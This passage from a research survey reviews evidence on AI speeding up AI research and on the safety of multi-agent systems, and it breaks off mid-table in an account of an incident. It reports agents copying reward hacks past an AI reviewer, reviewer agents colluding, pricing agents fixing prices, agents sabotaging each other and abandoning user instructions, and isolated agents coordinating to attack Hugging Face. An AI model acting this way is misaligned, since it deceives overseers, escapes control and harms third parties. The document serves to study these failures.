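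The problems were also tidier than most research, since a model could usually learn within ten minutes how good its solution was. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Models were worse than experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

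Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of when AI research can sustain its own acceleration. In a fully automated laboratory, research could sustain its acceleration under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it could do so only in the upper half of that range, and it could not do so at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

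### Inventing a method

Models do much worse when the task is to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

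TasteVal mostly rewards an efficient search among known options. Suppose a training recipe has ten settings with five possible values each, or about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰). A model that knows the research literature and learns from each result can find a good combination quickly. But if an improvement depends on an ingredient that nobody has described, searching those combinations faster will not find it.

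Jaffe and Sherburn looked for inventions in 540 of the models' final solutions. Some adjusted a known recipe, others combined published ideas, and a few altered a published idea, but none contained a new component. None of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts contained one either. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new methods when it gave agents an optimisation problem without internet access, although newer models such as Fable 5 did far better than others.

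The human experts in TasteVal invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% adjusted known recipes, 72% combined published ideas and 8% altered a single published idea. Forty hours of computing on a well-defined problem may leave little room for invention, so TasteVal does not show that people are better at inventing than AI.

The two tests also set very different human standards. TasteVal compares a model with the best of a few experts who had the same budget. Epoch AI compared models with a method already known to be good, after the research community had tried many others that failed. A model could match a typical expert and still fall far short of Epoch AI's standard.

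### Carrying out a whole study

Real research also involves deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can do this, using the questions behind two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data.

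For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

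The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. They began with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, then rejected them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the study.

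Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw almost all of the same failures. They plan to test newer models.

How much these failures matter depends on the kind of research the leading companies do. If progress comes mostly from many small improvements that a computer can score, TasteVal is the better guide, and AI is already very useful. If progress depends on occasional new ideas and on knowing when a project has failed, the other two tests are more informative. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much each kind of work contributes.

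### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including subagents and agents running in parallel. The figure measures effort rather than results, so if four agents attempt the same problem and three fail, the running time of all four still counts towards the total.

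OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone. The company does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as these figures.

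Anthropic's figures describe how work is divided between people and AI. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers, and Anthropic reports that it is handing a growing share of development to AI. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people make less than 10% of decisions about direction, and it considers Claude able to do the incremental work between major changes of approach. This estimate counts all decisions equally, regardless of importance. If Claude makes 95 choices about the next small experiment and a person makes five about which projects to fund, the person still largely determines where the research goes.

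Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually high score by one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

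A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported. He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much looser definition than Anthropic's. The statements may be compatible, because AI could contribute a great deal while progress continued at its usual pace. The pace may also have changed after the October report. Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the index.

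### Why the share of code is not the speed of progress

AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of useful code a day, and AI then adds 900 lines that nobody would have bothered to write. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team produces no more useful code than before. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

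Coding is only part of research. If it takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, or about 1.6 times the original speed. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.67 times, because the experiments and decisions would still take as long.

Asking staff how much faster they work with AI avoids some of these problems but depends on their judgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit.

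Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) found that many software developers would not take part in a trial because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. The developers who refused may be those who benefit most from AI, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR also could not reliably time people who used several agents at once.

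### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. However, METR (2026) noted in July that an acceleration becomes visible only after it has produced a better model. Researchers also have to separate AI's contribution from those of people and additional computing power.

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October, with access to staff, internal data and the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

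METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was much less certain of this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

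Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a far larger effect in informal polls, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that the two figures may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

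1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's illustration, where each normally contributes a factor of three a year, doubling the pace means a factor of 81. Computing still supplies only 3, so software must supply 27, or 3³, which is three times its normal rate of growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
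2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments grows no faster, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive to maintain the new pace.

This explains how individual researchers could speed up far more than the company as a whole. It does not confirm the staff's estimate, because Cotra's figure follows from her assumptions about how labour and computing combine. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling would require a larger gain in productivity.

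### Automated research on safety

The same abilities can help researchers make AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

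This is substantial evidence of a benefit, but only for failures that people had already identified and could measure. A method that makes a small model less sycophantic may not help with a failure that appears only in a much more capable model. Much of safety research also lacks an automatic check that can confirm a result, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that research agents generally have their clearest successes where such a check exists.

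AI systems are also poor at choosing which safety research to pursue. Anthropic's TASTE test consists of 92 pairs of research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton reported that the best model agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance. Automated safety research may therefore speed up work on known problems without helping much to find important unknown ones. Safeguards could still fall behind, as the amplification argument predicts, if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research.

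### How the figures compare with the thresholds

Only one of the companies' thresholds has a published measurement close to the required level.

| Threshold | Most relevant evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "research intern" for well-defined tasks | Possibly close, but people often have to intervene |
| OpenAI, Critical | No published measure of the time between model generations | Unclear, though OpenAI describes a full automated researcher as a goal for 2028 |
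| Anthropic, replacing all research staff | Staff use AI mainly as an assistant | Not reached |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress about 1.9 times as fast | The confidence interval includes the required doubling |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | No significant speed-up in October | Not reached in October |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | People involved in about 88% of code changes | Not reached |

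Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already done so. The estimate of 1.9 does not settle the question, especially because Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest it sustained without much help from AI. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, an earlier period could provide a higher baseline. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident.

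Each company chooses what to measure, collects the data and decides what to publish. Readers therefore cannot use OpenAI's hours of agent work, Google DeepMind's code changes and Anthropic's benchmark index to rank the three companies by speed. A company may also exaggerate how much AI helps to impress investors, or understate it to avoid stricter safeguards.

METR's assessment is a partial exception. It covers only Anthropic, which supplied the data and could redact anything that was not public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the assessment harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating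 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even this limited access exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's account of itself. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the risk. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version called an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

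## Experiments on groups of agents

Experiments on groups of AI agents test whether agents achieve more together than they would with the same computing power and no communication, and whether they behave worse together than alone. The results can differ, since a group may do the work no better than one agent but still cheat far more often.

### Tasks that divide well

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised group, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task with one another, and a hybrid group combines discussion with an orchestrator. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, using the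 same tools and instructions and similar computing budgets.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Best group, relative to one agent | Worst group, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
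| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third considers the effects on operations. The Minecraft tasks, however, have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. The group used much of its budget on messages about the recipe and inventory.

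Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule of thumb has exceptions, such as the small gain on office tasks.

The study's best-known finding is that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of what the agents did. Independent groups did not give 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. They succeeded 37.0% of the time overall, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0 ÷ 53.4).

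The token budgets were also very small by current standards, averaging 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so each message between agents used a noticeable share of the budget. The strongest models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most groups had no more than four members. The results help explain why a group's structure matters, but they are less useful for predicting what a hundred current agents could do in a week.

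In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. Depending on the system, between 41% and 86.7% of attempts failed. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types under three headings: poorly specified tasks or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Redesigning the systems improved their results, so weak models were not the only cause.

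Those failure rates come from GPT-4o-generation models and from tasks that varied in difficulty, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They also cannot show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

### Coordination or more computing

Many published tests of coordination do not account for the extra computation that a group uses. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group outperformed a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times and combine its answers, usually by majority vote.

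One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Having five agents debate used more computing than taking a simple vote on the answers they gave before debating, and the results were worse. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, the debate was right 71.5% of the time and the vote 74.7%. Debate looked beneficial when compared with a single answer, which was right 67.0% of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why discussion can do harm. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer. In each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. The expected change in p is:

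(1 − p) × a − p × b

Accuracy falls if p is above a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, that threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It still suggests one reason why groups may gain less from talking as their members become more capable.

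Discussion can help more when agents know different things. If every agent has the same information, their messages cannot add to it, although the extra computing may help them use it.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design groups of agents, including AFlow, the optimiser that lost most of its refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A single model that answered five times and took a vote among its answers usually did better, at as little as a tenth of the cost. The main exception was the two strongest models on very hard mathematics. Many of the automatic designs gave agents overlapping roles or amounted to little more than a vote. On a set of financial puzzles, a group designed by human experts did much better than the automatic ones, so the weakness lay largely in the automatic designs.

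The PACE audit's nine studies include those by Kim and colleagues and by Jwalapuram and colleagues, so the audit doesn't independently confirm their results. A separate experiment, *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. A team scored 0.015 higher than a single agent making the same number of model calls, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power, it only tied with the single agent.

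Comparing a group of agents with a single agent on the same computing budget helps decide whether coordination deserves its own rating, separate from the danger of having a lot of computing power. This is not always the right comparison for a risk assessment, because a criminal with money to spend cares about what the group can do in total and may prefer fifty agents that finish tonight to one that finishes next month.

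### Newer models in larger groups

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described tests of larger groups running more recent models. Teams of agents can outperform single agents at cyber tasks, although in Anthropic's comparison, a coordinated group and separate agents got similar results when they worked on the same code with the same amount of computing power.

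Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents could talk on a forum and propose changes to a shared code base. Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but few of these became part of the game, often because the proposals conflicted with one another. Groups running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only groups running Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

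The later models coordinated better, but all the games were bad. The improvement shows that the ability to coordinate can change quickly between generations, and an assessor who tested only Opus 4.6 would have underestimated the later models.

A second test measured whether agents share what they know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but the agents' private facts together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These groups did worse than chance because they settled on what everyone already believed.

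Copies of a model also made the same choices without consulting one another. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In one run of another experiment, agents competing for a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. Each agent had a sensible reason to keep asking, but their combined requests made the system almost useless.

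### How the first cheat appears

The most detailed evidence on conduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study. It consists of 17 preregistered experiments, meaning Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each before running it. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

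Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

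Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated.

The agents cheated because of a sentence in the team instructions, not because they were in a team. The sentence was an ordinary description of how the checking worked, explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence led agents to cheat even though the instructions still included a rule against it.

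### How cheating spreads

In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves could explain some of this gap, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record, so that agents facing the same problems differed only in what they saw.

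| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which was especially likely to copy cheats, so the headline figures mostly describe that model. These results don't show that Anthropic's models are immune, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

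Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether a cheat could spread through a larger organisation. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It grew by about 40% a round, as expected if each cheat leads to more than one new cheat. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

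Cheating seemed to spread further when Vaid linked agents at random than when linked agents shared neighbours, but the experiment was too small to settle this. Seeing honest teammates fail could also increase cheating. Of the agents that saw six teammates submit honest code and fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record.

### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

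Vaid tested whether approval explained why agents copied cheats by showing them the same code with different labels in the record. The label made a large difference, but most agents still copied a planted cheat labelled "rejected", which suggests that approval was not the only reason for copying. In a separate test, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

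Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it was almost perfect by the usual measure of a monitor, the share of violations it catches. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well.

Vaid's first explanation is that an accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters and why agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

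Warnings from honest agents helped more. When the record carried no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, one warning cut the number from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

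This may help to explain why the objectors among Google DeepMind's 100 mathematical agents failed. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak, but they could not enforce the rules. The agents solved 37 problems honestly. An exploit that one of them shared then helped to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, while the automatic grader kept accepting fake proofs.

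### What carried over to new tasks

A cheat is more worrying if it changes how an agent behaves afterwards. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation as the first, but with an empty record. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not.

The effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, with figures of 39% and 32%. In the networks of 256, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The habit therefore seems to have lasted mainly through the conversation, since the weights never changed. It could persist in more ways if companies keep agents running for days or train new models on records of accepted work.

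All 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that seeing a cheat can cause cheating, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Outside the laboratory, behaviour seems to have spread between agents in the Hugging Face incident, though Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear.

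### Collusion between agents that check each other

Unlike copying a teammate's cheat, which requires no agreement, collusion usually involves agents that each rely on the other to go along. Experiments test either instructed or spontaneous collusion. In tests of instructed collusion, people tell agents to work together against a rule or a monitor, as OpenAI does when it asks teams of models to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests show what agents could do for an attacker. In tests of spontaneous collusion, researchers give agents an ordinary goal and watch whether they collude anyway, which is closer to the risk an honest operator faces. Researchers still choose the incentives in these tests, and those incentives can push agents towards collusion.

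Cahyono (2026) studied spontaneous collusion in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents checked each other's work on software and were allowed to approve it only after reading the complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so they could never approve anything without breaking this rule. But they earned points for correct verdicts, and the work was usually sound, so approving it usually earned them points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents approved. Shi and colleagues, who designed this test, had seen such behaviour in 94% of runs across ten models.

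Cahyono saved 45 pairs of agents at the point where they had begun to collude, then restarted each pair under different conditions.

| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Told the agents that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalised improper approvals without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
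| Penalised them and explained why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stopped rewards and wiped both agents' memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of episodes in which both agents approved. Pairs that had never received rewards did not collude, so agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue.

Replacing one of the two agents only partly stopped the collusion. When rewards stopped, the new agent never approved improperly, but the old one still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, the new agent learned to approve improperly too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one old agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. It also returned when the new agent ran a different company's model.

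The most effective fix was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that they had learned to accept summaries as good enough, and had not agreed to protect each other. "Collusion" may be too strong a word for two agents ignoring an impossible rule. The result can be just as bad for an operator, because reviewers that have stopped asking for evidence will miss faults.

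### Price-fixing

Pricing games come closer to the ordinary meaning of collusion, because agents gain at their customers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a market where all had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the channel was removed, they still colluded by reading the public listings and matching one another's prices to the penny, though this was harder to prove.

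Earlier experiments suggest one way pricing agents can raise prices above the competitive level without an agreement. The agents often mention the danger of a price war in their reasoning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted statements about this danger into the agents' reasoning and reran the market from that point, and prices rose significantly. Small changes to the agents' instructions can also alter how far prices rise above the competitive level, even when the instructions don't mention collusion.

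Collusion may be easier to break in larger or more varied markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents told to value future profits raised prices above the level expected without collusion by 36% in markets with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents focused only on the present round did not raise prices. When language models and an older kind of pricing algorithm sold in the same market, they could not sustain high prices, apparently because the older algorithm did not recognise the language models' signals.

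The same model could therefore look dangerous in a market of three and almost harmless in a market of five, so a single rating for collusion, as in Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones, could mislead. The result from the mixed market also differs from that of Cahyono's experiment, where a partner from another company soon joined in. Both of Cahyono's agents were language models that could explain themselves in words, which may matter more than who built them.

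### Agents with conflicting orders

Agents may also harm one another's work when nobody has asked them to compete. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, with every model tested, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

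Models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. Agents using Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, and many groups that reached one removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. However, agents using Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the more capable agents were not better behaved in every way.

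In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent using the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users first.

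## Incidents involving coordinating agents and self-rewriting malware

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had much less control over them than researchers have in experiments, where they can usually stop the agents at any time. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

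### A shared channel between isolated agents

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a shared internal service to ask other agents for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

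OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' part in the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

### How the agents divided the work

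Of the messages and files in the channel that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half shared information or ideas, and another quarter asked questions. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

Some agents took charge. The agent that started the channel handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then organised several research projects and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to 5% two days later, as other coordinators became busier.

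Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

Agents other than the first coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate "lanes", so shutting down the first coordinator would probably not have stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, the drop in activity does not show how much the coordinators mattered.

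The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could "own" a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding when its file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

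### Agents that risked their own tasks

The agents could answer some questions only through experiments that might wreck the experimenter's own run. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer's record ends right after its experiment, and the others warned one another not to repeat it. Another agent agreed to take part, then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, saying the result would "save hundreds", and it apparently went ahead.

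Many of the volunteers had almost nothing to lose by these sacrifices, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing the test. One agent that did have something to lose invented one of the risky experiments and prepared to run it, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

### Why so many joined the attack

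Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

This figure describes agents that were already cooperating against the rules. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents OpenAI launched used the channel. Agents that found it were very likely to join the attack, but most never found it.

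The investigators used an AI model to label the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. These agents all joined during the busiest hour, and each could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
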